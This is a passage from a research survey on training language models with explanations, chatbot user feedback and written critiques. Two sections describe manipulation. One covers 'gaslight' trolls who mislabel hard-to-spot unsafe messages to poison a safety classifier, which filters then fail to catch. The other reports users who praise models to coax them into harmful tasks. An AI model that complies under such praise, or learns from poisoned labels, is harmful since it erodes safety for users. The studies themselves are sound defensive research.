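If the description mentions a red belly, the network lowers its loss by recording belly colour in the prototype. The researchers discard the writing component after training, so the program does not describe new images.

They tested the method on the shape problems and on photographs of birds. In the bird problems, the network saw one image of each of five species and had to classify other images as one of the five. Guessing would score 50% on shapes and 20% on birds. Crowdworkers had written the bird descriptions for individual photographs, and the researchers used only 20 descriptions per species.

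| Method | Shapes, pretrained image network | Shapes, network trained from scratch | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Descriptions as hypotheses | 66.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| Descriptions as a side task | 67.3 | 68.8 | 61.2 |

The side task that had failed for Andreas and colleagues now did at least as well as their own method. Mu and colleagues traced the difference to the 2017 side-task network, which had separate components for the example images and the new image. Only the component for the example images learned to predict descriptions, so the other one overfitted. On birds, writing descriptions at test time hurt performance because the program had too little text to learn from and sometimes described a bird wrongly.

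That leaves the question whether any text would have served as a side task. Mu and colleagues trained the network again on altered descriptions:

- With only the colour words, or with everything except the colour words, the network gained less than with complete descriptions.
- Shuffling the words within each description reduced the gain on birds but made little difference on shapes.
- Giving each task the descriptions of another one lowered accuracy on shapes. On birds, the network still did no worse than without language.

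So the descriptions did more than provide an arbitrary extra task, at least on shapes. The insensitivity to word order is more surprising, because every shape concept is a spatial relation between two objects, and a shuffled description no longer specifies which object is above or beside the other. Mu and colleagues suggested that the network could infer the relation from the example images once it knew which shapes to look at. On this task, then, descriptions worked largely as lists of relevant objects. The researchers conceded that lists of attributes would probably bring similar gains, but noted that sentences are easier for people to write and don't require them to decide in advance which attributes matter.

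### Explanations as input to a pretrained model

*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) used the Spouse and Disease tasks that Hancock and colleagues had used, along with TACRED. The earlier systems needed a parser, but *ExpBERT* gave BERT the sentence together with an explanation such as "{person 1} and {person 2} went on a honeymoon", with the two names filled in. This BERT had already been trained on MultiNLI, another collection of inference problems, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each explanation, it produces 768 numbers that reflect how the explanation relates to the sentence. With 40 explanations, a Spouse sentence therefore gets 30,720 extra numbers. A small classifier learns from labeled sentences how to use them, while BERT's own parameters stay frozen.

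The explanations apply to the whole task rather than to particular examples, so the program can use them on new sentences without revealing any labels. Murty and colleagues compared several ways of using them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| What the classifier receives besides the sentence | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Words and phrases from the explanations | 53.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 |
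| Parser's reading of the explanations | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| Parser's reading of Hancock and colleagues' explanations | 58.3 | 49.7 | – |
| BERT's reading of random words | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |
| One probability from BERT per explanation | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| BERT's full reading of the explanations | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

The keyword control gained almost nothing, so on these tasks the explanations did more than name useful words. On Spouse, 3.5 of the 10.6 points gained remained when random words replaced the explanations' words, so a third of the improvement did not depend on their meaning. On Disease, random words gave no gain.

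Murty and colleagues also added the Spouse explanations one group at a time. The score rose from 52.9 to 55.2 with ten paraphrases of "{person 1} is married to {person 2}", to 57.0 with explanations about children and engagements, to 60.1 with explanations of why a pair is not married, and to 63.5 with a miscellaneous group. A broad set of reasons seems to help, but each group also added thousands of numbers to the classifier's input, and the researchers did not repeat the steps with random words.

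Annotator effort can't explain these gains. Each explanation took the researchers a minute or less, so the Spouse set took at most about 40 minutes. With those explanations, the classifier needed 2,000 labeled sentences to perform as well as it did with 22,000 and no explanations. The researchers did not run a comparison at equal time, but labeling another 20,000 sentences would take far longer than 40 minutes.

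Freezing BERT turned out to be more important. Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, repeated the experiments and also fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters. They then replaced the explanations with four placeholder tokens between the two names. These tokens start as random vectors, and training adjusts them.

| Setting | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
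|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no explanations | 52.9 | 49.7 | – |
| Frozen, explanations | 63.5 | 52.4 | – |
| Frozen, trained placeholders | 64.7 | 53.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned, no explanations | 75.5 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned, explanations | 76.0 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuned, trained placeholders | 76.7 | 57.3 | 67.6 |

Fine-tuning without explanations raised the Spouse score by 22.6 points, more than twice the gain from adding explanations to a frozen model. When the model was fine-tuned, adding explanations changed scores by less than a point, and replacing every word in them with a random word usually made no difference. Explanations also no longer reduced the number of labels the model needed, and they made training 20 to 32 times slower.

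Cui and Chen concluded that explanations help mainly by giving the model additional context that training can adjust, not through their content. Their results support the narrower claim that a large number of labels can replace explanations. When they froze the placeholders as well as BERT, training on Spouse failed to converge and the Disease score fell to 45.4, below the score without any extra text. Extra space alone therefore did not help a frozen model. The placeholders became useful only after training on thousands of labels (about 22,000 for Spouse), and that training may have given them some of the information in the explanations. The experiment can't show that the explanations' content was useless to a frozen model, and on Spouse random words did worse than the original ones.

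The two studies disagree about the Disease dataset. Murty and colleagues found that using random words in place of explanations eliminated the whole gain, while Cui and Chen, averaging three runs, found that it eliminated none. The gain is under three points, so the studies may disagree only because they used different random words.

### A task that requires explanations

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, asked under what conditions explanations can help at all. They began with the usual description of training as a search for the parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and labels Y:

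p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

An explanation can enter this formula in three places. It can be a target that the model predicts along with Y, as in *e-SNLI*. It can be an input alongside X, as in *ExpBERT*. It can also shape the prior p(θ), the preference for some models over others before training. Hase and Bansal classified the labeling rules of Hancock and colleagues this way.

The same information can often take more than one of these roles. Suppose a taxi costs €2 per kilometre by day and €4 by night. The remark "this was a night trip" can be a second input, alongside the distance, to a formula that covers both cases, or it can set the rate at €4 before anyone looks at the distance. Hase and Bansal gave a similar regression example to explain why such different methods had all had some success.

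They considered inputs the most promising role, but people can't be expected to explain every new example, and their explanations would reveal the labels. They therefore had the model look up explanations of earlier examples. For a new input x, a retrieval model compares the vector of x with the vectors of all the training explanations, and a classifier reads x together with the closest ones. The prediction averages over the retrieved explanations e:

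p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x)

During training, the model never retrieves an example's own explanation.

One controlled test used an invented task with known explanations. One input is a sequence of 20 numbers that starts with 962 and 1. The rest include two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s. The number 962 is an index for a hidden rule, which the explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) gives. Because the second number in the sequence is 1, the model must compare the number of 80s with the number of 40s. There are more 80s, so the label is 1. If the second number were 2, the model would compare 17s with 27s instead. The training set had 5,000 sequences and 500 indexes, so ten sequences shared each explanation. The classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

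| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 sequences, no explanations | below 65% |
| 50,000 sequences, no explanations | 87% |
| 5,000 sequences, explanations from an untrained search | about 91% |
| 5,000 sequences, explanations from a trained search | above 98% |

One explained sequence therefore helped more than ten unexplained ones. But the explanation's content had to be usable. When the researchers removed the index from the sequences, the search had nothing to match, and accuracy fell to 54.7%. When each explanation applied to only one sequence and the test used new indexes, the gain over the baseline shrank from about 37 points to 7.6, even though similar indexes now had similar rules. Without that similarity, other sequences' explanations contained no information about the new rule, yet the gain was still 4.3 points. Some of the gain in that setting evidently had a cause other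 than the explanations' content.

Intuitively, an explanation should help by pointing out which of two features causes the label. Hase and Bansal tested this by making the two pairs of numbers agree throughout the training data, so that the labels alone couldn't show which pair mattered. The explanations didn't help, and test accuracy was about 75%. A model can reach this score with a rule that mixes the two pairs. The pairs agree on half the test examples, and the rule is right on all of those and on half of the rest.

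Accuracy was also about 75% when the pairs were uncorrelated and the explanation named only the pair that counted. A person would take this as an instruction to count those two numbers, but to the model they were two more numbers at the end of a sequence. Accuracy exceeded 99% only when the explanations were complete and the pairs were uncorrelated. The researchers warned against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its author does.

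### No gain on existing data

Hase and Bansal then used the same method on e-SNLI and on the two relation-extraction datasets from Wang and colleagues' study, TACRED (169 explanations) and SemEval (203 explanations). The table gives the change in accuracy from adding retrieved explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, for different numbers of training labels.

| | 5,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 50,000 labels | All labels |
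|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | +0.21 ± 1.00 | +0.51 ± 0.98 | −0.35 ± 0.92 | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | +0.52 ± 2.29 | – | – | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | +0.28 ± 0.81 | +0.63 ± 0.78 | – | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. By comparison, doubling the TACRED labels from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points without explanations.

The experiment can't rule out small gains, since seven of the nine changes are positive and the intervals are wide, especially for SemEval. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure on TACRED, where about 80% of the examples have no relation, so Murty and colleagues reported F1 scores. But a gain as large as the 37 points on the number sequences would have been obvious.

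Hase and Bansal used the number sequences to derive six conditions for their method to work. The explanation must give the model information it can't easily infer from the input alone. It must have a recognisable link to new inputs, such as the index, and be relevant to more than one example. The model must be able to work out how to interpret it. The classifier must be reasonably good before the retrieval model's training begins, and vice versa. Runs that trained both from the start failed.

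"When Can Models Learn From Explanations?" suggested that at least one condition for learning from explanations doesn't hold for the existing data sets, but couldn't determine which. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is about a baby playing with a guitar, the hypothesis is "A blonde baby", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." RoBERTa had probably picked up that fact before it saw any explanations, and few other pairs depend on it. The TACRED explanations may fail for a different reason. "Between SUBJ and OBJ the phrase 's husband' occurs" applies to many sentences, but a model with thousands of labels can learn that pattern without the explanation.

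### Where explanations helped

The number of labels helps reconcile the positive results with Hase and Bansal's. Wang and colleagues found their TACRED explanations about as useful as 2,500 labels. Hase and Bansal used nearly the same explanations, but their smallest TACRED training set had 5,000 labels, which probably already supplied most of what the explanations could add. Descriptions of images helped most clearly in tasks with one to four examples of each new concept.

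The studies also used explanations differently in training. Wang and colleagues used them as rules to label thousands of new sentences, so a single explanation could affect much of the training data. Hase and Bansal used them as extra text alongside sentences that already had labels, and had no unlabeled data to apply them to.

Hase and Bansal thought explanations had little promise as targets because four earlier studies of text tasks, including *e-SNLI*, had found no gain in accuracy. Mu and colleagues' results count against generalizing from those studies. Their descriptions, which were also targets, raised accuracy by 3 to 12 points, depending on the images and the network. The labels in each of their tasks were consistent with many possible categories, and the descriptions helped narrow these down. SNLI has half a million labels, which leave much less ambiguity for explanations to resolve.

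Hase and Bansal expected language models to need explanations less as they store more knowledge in their parameters. They also expected models to get better at interpreting explanations, which would make good explanations more useful on some tasks.

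## Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

People wrote the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested because researchers asked them to. Chatbot users usually comment on an answer because they still need a better one, and each comment responds to something the system did.

Records of conversations with deployed chatbots are harder to interpret than experimental data. The users chose to use the system, so they may differ from people who didn't, and many never comment on an answer, so their opinions are missing. The records also lack ground truth. In the Mechanical Turk experiments of 2016, the workers who played the teacher could see the correct answers, whereas a user who writes "that's wrong" may be mistaken, joking or asking for something new.

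The first studies of this kind compromised by using paid workers in place of real users. The workers talked to a working chatbot and did not have the correct replies.

### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot", which makes small talk and collects its own training examples. It picks each reply from 127,712 that people had written in earlier conversations. The network turns the conversation and every candidate reply into vectors and chooses the reply whose vector has the highest dot product with the conversation's.

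The chatbot trains on three tasks:

- *Dialogue*: choose the next reply, given the conversation so far.
- *Satisfaction*: estimate from the user's latest message, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the user is happy with the conversation.
- *Feedback*: predict what the user will say when the chatbot asks for help.

After each message from the user, the chatbot estimates how satisfied the user is. If the estimate is above 0.5, it saves the message as an example of a good reply to the conversation so far and continues chatting. Otherwise, it apologises and asks what it should have said. It saves the user's answer together with the conversation before its bad reply, and then asks for a new topic.

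In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic, and it answered that it was seeing a doctor about its knees. The user objected that this made no sense. When the chatbot asked for help, the user wrote that it could have chosen the beach or the woods, which describes a good reply but would not work as one. In a sample of 200 user answers to such requests for help, 53% would have worked word for word as the chatbot's reply, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% had a usable reply inside a longer sentence, 14.5% gave instructions, and 8% listed several options.

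The researchers trained on all these answers without cleaning them. The same network learned the dialogue and feedback tasks, with a marker in front of the feedback to distinguish the two. Unlike Weston's forward prediction, the feedback task leaves out the learner's own bad reply, so the user's answer works more like a roughly worded target. Because the chatbot asks for feedback only when something seems to have gone wrong, the answers should not be reduced to repeated "yes" responses, which caused forward prediction to collapse in the 2016 simulations.

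Imitating the user works in small talk only because both speakers have the same role. A customer service bot that imitated its users would learn to make complaints instead of resolving them. It could still learn from users' answers about what it should have said.

### What the extra conversations were worth

The ordinary training data were about 131,000 replies from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. The chatbot collected 60,000 user messages to imitate and 60,000 feedback answers from its own conversations. The satisfaction task needed only 1,000 rated examples. In the test, the chatbot had to pick a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates, so random guessing would score 5%. The columns show how many PersonaChat replies the chatbot had trained on.

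| Added from its own conversations | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 user messages | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 60,000 feedback answers | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Adding both feedback and imitated messages raised accuracy by 9.4 points with 20,000 PersonaChat replies, but by only 1.6 points with all of them. Starting from 20,000 replies, 120,000 new examples raised accuracy slightly more than 40,000 additional PersonaChat replies did (to 39.7 against 39.1), so one PersonaChat reply was about as useful as three new examples. On average, 20,000 feedback answers helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each answer addresses a mistake. Feedback collected after retraining was slightly more useful than feedback on the old chatbot's mistakes, with an accuracy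 of 37.1 against 36.7.

Choosing among 20 replies is much easier than choosing among thousands. With 10,000 candidates, the new examples raised accuracy from 0.8% to 2.0% for the smallest training set and from 2.5% to 2.8% for the largest. Several of those candidates may be good replies, which would lower the score unfairly. The test conversations were also between two people, so the scores don't show whether users liked the retrained chatbot better.

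When Hancock and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate about 32,000 of its own replies that had high satisfaction estimates, its accuracy fell from 30.3 to 22.7. Even with all the PersonaChat data, it fell from 44.7 to 40.4. The estimates were useful for identifying bad replies but not excellent ones, because people respond to bad replies in similar ways, such as "what are you talking about?", but just continue the conversation after a very good one. A classifier trained to find the top-rated replies never exceeded a precision of 0.70, even when it only had to find a tenth of them.

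Detecting dissatisfaction was much easier. With 1,000 rated examples, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.42 for a few hand-written patterns matching phrases like "that makes no sense". The researchers also tried having the chatbot ask for help whenever it was unsure which reply to choose. The best F1 score from this method was 0.56, where it caught 99% of the bad replies but only 39% of the replies it flagged were bad. The chatbot was often confident about its mistakes. The classifier's 0.84 is somewhat inflated because the researchers left out replies rated 2 out of 5, which are the hardest to classify.

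### Comparing kinds of feedback

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. The conversations were with two Meta chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which search the internet and use the results to write replies. Workers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau, and other workers tried to complete them with a chatbot's help. This produced more than 14,000 conversations, with over 210,000 messages in total.

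After each chatbot reply, the worker marked it as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and wrote a comment on what was wrong. The worker then said whether the problem was the search query, the use of the search results or something else, and accordingly wrote a better query, selected the relevant passage or wrote a better reply. The conversation continued from the corrected version, so even a poor chatbot could reach the later stages of a task.

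The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the better replies. With component-level feedback, they also trained the search step on the better queries and the reading step on the selected passages. Like Hancock and colleagues, they trained the chatbot to predict the comments. They also tried three methods for using the good/bad marks. In reranking, a second model learns to predict the marks and picks the best of several candidate replies. Reward-based learning also trains the chatbot on those picks. DIRECTOR applies the marks word by word, combining the usual probability of the next word with a second probability, learned from the marks, that the word belongs in a good reply. A fluent word that usually appears in bad replies therefore becomes less likely.

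The table shows the percentage of replies that workers judged good in new conversations.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Component-level corrections | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Good/bad marks, reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad marks, DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Component-level corrections and marks, DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

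Good/bad marks used with DIRECTOR did better than comments on both chatbots, contrary to what the one-bit argument would suggest. This result reflects how the comments were used more than their value, because learning to predict "you should have looked for cheaper hotels" doesn't directly teach a chatbot to look for them. Xu and colleagues thought better methods might exist and pointed to the refinement procedure that Scheurer and colleagues had just introduced.

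Component-level corrections helped more than better replies alone because they address the credit assignment problem by identifying which step failed. The advantage was 4.5 points for SeeKeR and 1.7 for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR generates the relevant information before it composes a reply, so a worker's correction can serve directly as training data for that step. But the table doesn't adjust for the different amounts of work that each kind of feedback requires. Selecting a passage takes longer than clicking "bad", and Xu and colleagues warned that asking for detailed feedback might drive unpaid users away.

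Retraining the best SeeKeR version on a second round of conversations, collected with the improved chatbots, raised its F1 score from 20.9 to 21.5 on tasks that weren't in the training data. F1 here measures word overlap with the reference replies. The feedback also helped train a much larger model. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on component-level corrections of chatbots with about 3 billion. Of its replies, 64.8% were rated good, compared with 43.0% for a general language model of the same size that was given a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations, so the corrections explain only part of this difference.

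### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta also opened BlenderBot 3 to the public, whose members were not paid to cooperate. Crowdworkers who read a sample of the public conversations rated 31% of the human messages as poor quality, for instance because they were nonsensical or ignored the chatbot. They found 42% of these poor-quality messages, or about 13% of all human messages in the sample, rude or inappropriate.

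Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether a program can learn to classify messages as safe or unsafe from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. The program trained on 200 messages with labels from about 20 simulated users. In most experiments, half of the users were helpers, who labeled correctly, and the other half were trolls of a single type. Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Other types of troll marked everything as safe or labeled carelessly. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, for example because they contained no swear words, and marked them all as safe.

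The simplest filter splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them and compares its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for every part, then drops the examples on which model and user disagree. A filter at the level of users drops everything from anyone whose labels disagree with the model too often. A third method combines the two, and a softer version gives each message a trust score:

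trust(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (average of f over the user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives the user's chosen label, and α is the weight on the message itself. Suppose f is 0.4 for two messages from different users. The first user's other messages average 0.9 and the second's average 0.3. With α = 0.5, the trust scores are 0.65 and 0.35. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps the first message and drops the second, whereas a filter that scored each message on its own would treat them alike.

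The table gives the classifier's error rate, in per cent, on 1,000 correctly labeled messages.

| Method | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Always "safe" | Careless | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4 | 31 | 21 | 16 | 21 |
| Drop suspicious examples | 5 | 19 | 20 | 8 | 31 |
| Drop suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 20 | 13 | 38 |
| Drop both | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Soft trust score | 4 | 15 | 17 | 9 | 30 |
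| Drop exactly the wrong labels | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Dropping all of a user's examples was too crude because it also removed trolls' correct labels. Dropping the worst users and then the suspicious examples from everyone else worked best in most cases, but only 54% of the examples this removed from the data with standard trolls were mislabeled.

All of these filters did worse than no filtering against gaslight trolls. The data contained no correctly labeled messages of the kind these trolls wrote, so the model had no basis for flagging their labels as wrong. When the program removed suspicious examples one by one, 71% of the examples it removed were correctly labeled, and it caught only 12% of the mislabeled ones.

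Real chat logs are closest to the hardest case because they have no safety labels, so a program that learns from them treats every message as acceptable by default. Ju and colleagues tested their approach on 527 public messages to BlenderBot 3, using an existing safety classifier to judge them. Considering a user's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than judging each message separately. This supports the approach, although the benchmark, in which half the users are trolls, is harsher than most deployments are likely to be.

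### What people say to language models

Since 2023, researchers have published large collections of conversations between the public and language models. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched one of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, for spontaneous feedback. It contains a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations and kept the 223 that were in English and not offensive. Of these, 77 contained feedback, or about a third, with 101 instances in total:

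| What the user does | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification, such as "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out a mistake and how to correct it | 18 |
| Points out a mistake without a correction | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | 9 |

Only 18 of the 101 instances resemble the corrections that paid teachers wrote. Praise is rare, probably because it can't get the user a better answer the way a complaint can.

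How often users give feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same five categories but labeled every user message after the first. They labeled 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. They also labeled conversations from LMSYS, but reused ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so those rates are too high to represent typical conversations. Even the WildChat rate seems too high to measure dissatisfaction, because almost any follow-up request in a long conversation can be read as a sign that the previous answer lacked something.

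*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes explicit user feedback as rare and looks for a way to do without it. The researchers recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers. Adding these signals to a model that predicts which answer people prefer raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. Unpaid users may not agree to let a webcam track their eyes.

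The feedback that people do write is also hard to extract automatically. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to extract it from the hand-checked conversations. The model marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, giving a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. They then ran it on the rest of LMSYS and obtained 173,859 examples, of which more than half are probably false by the same standard. Liu and colleagues tried a newer model and a better prompt on complete conversations, and reached a precision of 0.61 but a recall of 0.36.

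Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, where many people come to test the models, some users praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer who trains a model to repeat praised answers will also reinforce answers that were praised for these reasons.

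### When training on the logs helps

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the originals' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had no chat training, so training on almost any conversations would have helped. With GPT-4 as judge, the largest model won 78% of its comparisons when fine-tuned on praised answers and 75% when fine-tuned on randomly chosen conversations. With two other automatic judges, the difference was 4 and 6 points. The feedback therefore added little, and most of the improvement came from imitating chatbots.

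Liu and colleagues wanted to use the content of complaints, not just the fact that users complained. They selected requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint, then used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new answers. In one condition they gave it only the request, and in the other they added the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 requests with their new answers. The table shows the results with WildChat logs on two tests, both graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

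| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, marked by praise or complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

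Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it lowered Vicuna's score by nearly 5 points and Mistral's by 20, leaving Vicuna worse than it had been without any training. With LMSYS logs, using the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it improved the MT-Bench score only for Vicuna.

One likely reason is that complaints often express a wish that wasn't in the request. In an example from a later paper by the same group as the 2024 study, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe learns to guess at wishes that most people don't have. This would do little harm on short, vague questions, where guessing may even help, but more on WildBench's detailed requests, which leave less to guess. Liu and colleagues offered a similar explanation.

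In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to judge which real user complaints would apply to anyone who made the same request. The model judged that only 47.9% would, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. About half of the complaints may therefore be unsuitable for changing how a model answers everyone.

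A single message can also mix both kinds. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and compares them with the original request. A part counts as a fix if it asks for something every fully valid answer would need, such as a corrected fact. A wish for an analogy from cooking is an optional refinement, and an unrelated request for a poem provides no information about the original task. The method uses only the fixes to train the model's default behaviour. It trains the model, without showing it the fix, to approximate the word probabilities the original model would give if shown the fix. A second penalty discourages other changes. A separate component learns when to add an optional refinement to an answer. The paper reports strong results on two benchmarks, but one uses simulated feedback.

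### Can a judge see the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that studies like Liu's underestimate feedback because of how they measure success. To create cases with a known right answer, they took OpenAI's o3 answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model plant an error in each answer, in four different ways. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that a command to delete inactive users would delete every user. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers using simulated feedback of varying detail. The table shows the percentage of errors they corrected.

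| What the feedback contains | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49.2 | 86.3 |
| That the answer is wrong | 59.5 | 89.7 |
| What is wrong | 65.9 | 92.8 |
| How to fix it | 80.8 | 95.6 |

The figures fit the one-bit argument. A bare "wrong" helps, and more informative comments help more, especially for the weaker model.

The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge pairs of answers written with and without feedback. Where only the answer with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's correct answer in just 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints from logs. The judge seemed to reward changes of style and to miss the kinds of error that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't find by itself. It did much better with Qwen's answers to the planted errors, at 80.9%, presumably because it could recognise the mistakes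 of a much weaker model.

The evidence from real complaints is weaker. An answer counted as fixed if it did what the complaint asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators agreed with these judgements only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test with planted errors doesn't have these problems, but it includes no mistaken or malicious users.

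The objection applies most directly to one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. When an automatic judge could see the complaint, it preferred the answers that used it in 48% of cases, compared with 19% when it couldn't. The objection explains the fall on WildBench less well, because those scores came from new requests, with no complaints for the judge to overlook. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expected their findings to hold for training too, but they tested only revisions of single answers.

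## Fine-tuning large language models on written critiques

In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 test, models revised an answer after reading a comment, but their parameters did not change. Critique-based fine-tuning trains a model on such revisions so that its later answers improve without a comment. When Scheurer and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2022, it was unclear whether a language model could follow written corrections reliably enough to produce this training data. Earlier systems had used a semantic parser or a specially trained feedback network to apply corrections.

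### Model size and the ability to follow a correction

Scheurer and colleagues first tried a task with only one right answer. A program generated sentences with up to ten insults, such as one calling somebody a jerk, a nice person and an idiot. The researchers told the model to remove up to three specified words and leave the rest unchanged, and counted an output as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. The table gives the percentage correct for four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and for versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The sizes of the three smaller models are estimates.

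| Parameters | GPT-3 | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

The paper concludes that only the largest models incorporate feedback accurately. "Accurately" is too strong for a model that fails more than 60% of the time on a task any text editor can do perfectly, although exact matching is a strict test. Extra training on instructions did not help.

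The size requirement applied to that generation of models, but small models can clearly use written corrections now. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, is about a twentieth of the size of the largest GPT-3, yet comments greatly improved its repairs. The two tasks are too different to compare directly.

### From a critique to a training example

Let c be the text to summarise, x₀ the model's first summary and f a person's critique of it. A model writes several refinements from c, x₀ and f, and a scoring rule picks one of them, x\*. The developers then fine-tune a model to reduce

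loss = −ln p(x\* | c)

The critique does not appear in this loss. It affects training only through x\*, whereas forward prediction makes the teacher's reply itself the target.

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers themselves wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which then produced 20 refinements of each. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on one refinement per post and compared its summaries of 100 new posts with those the posters had written themselves. Evaluators preferred the model's summary 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 44% for a GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries, 35% for InstructGPT and 19% for GPT-3 without further training.

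The remarkable claim that the model matched human performance after 100 comments rests on weak evidence. Evaluators preferred the new model to the one trained on first summaries 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The evaluators were also the researchers who wrote the critiques.

Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 31 paid annotators and up to 5,000 critiques. Each critique had to address a summary's most important shortcoming, and 77% concerned missing information. The same annotator also chose the better of two other summaries of the post and wrote an ideal one. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, so they set a higher standard. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each method's summaries to the annotators' on 698 new posts. The researchers ran two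 evaluations, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method, with 5,000 training examples | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned on its first summaries | 27.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuned on refinements | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuned to write a critique, then a refinement | – | 26.1 |
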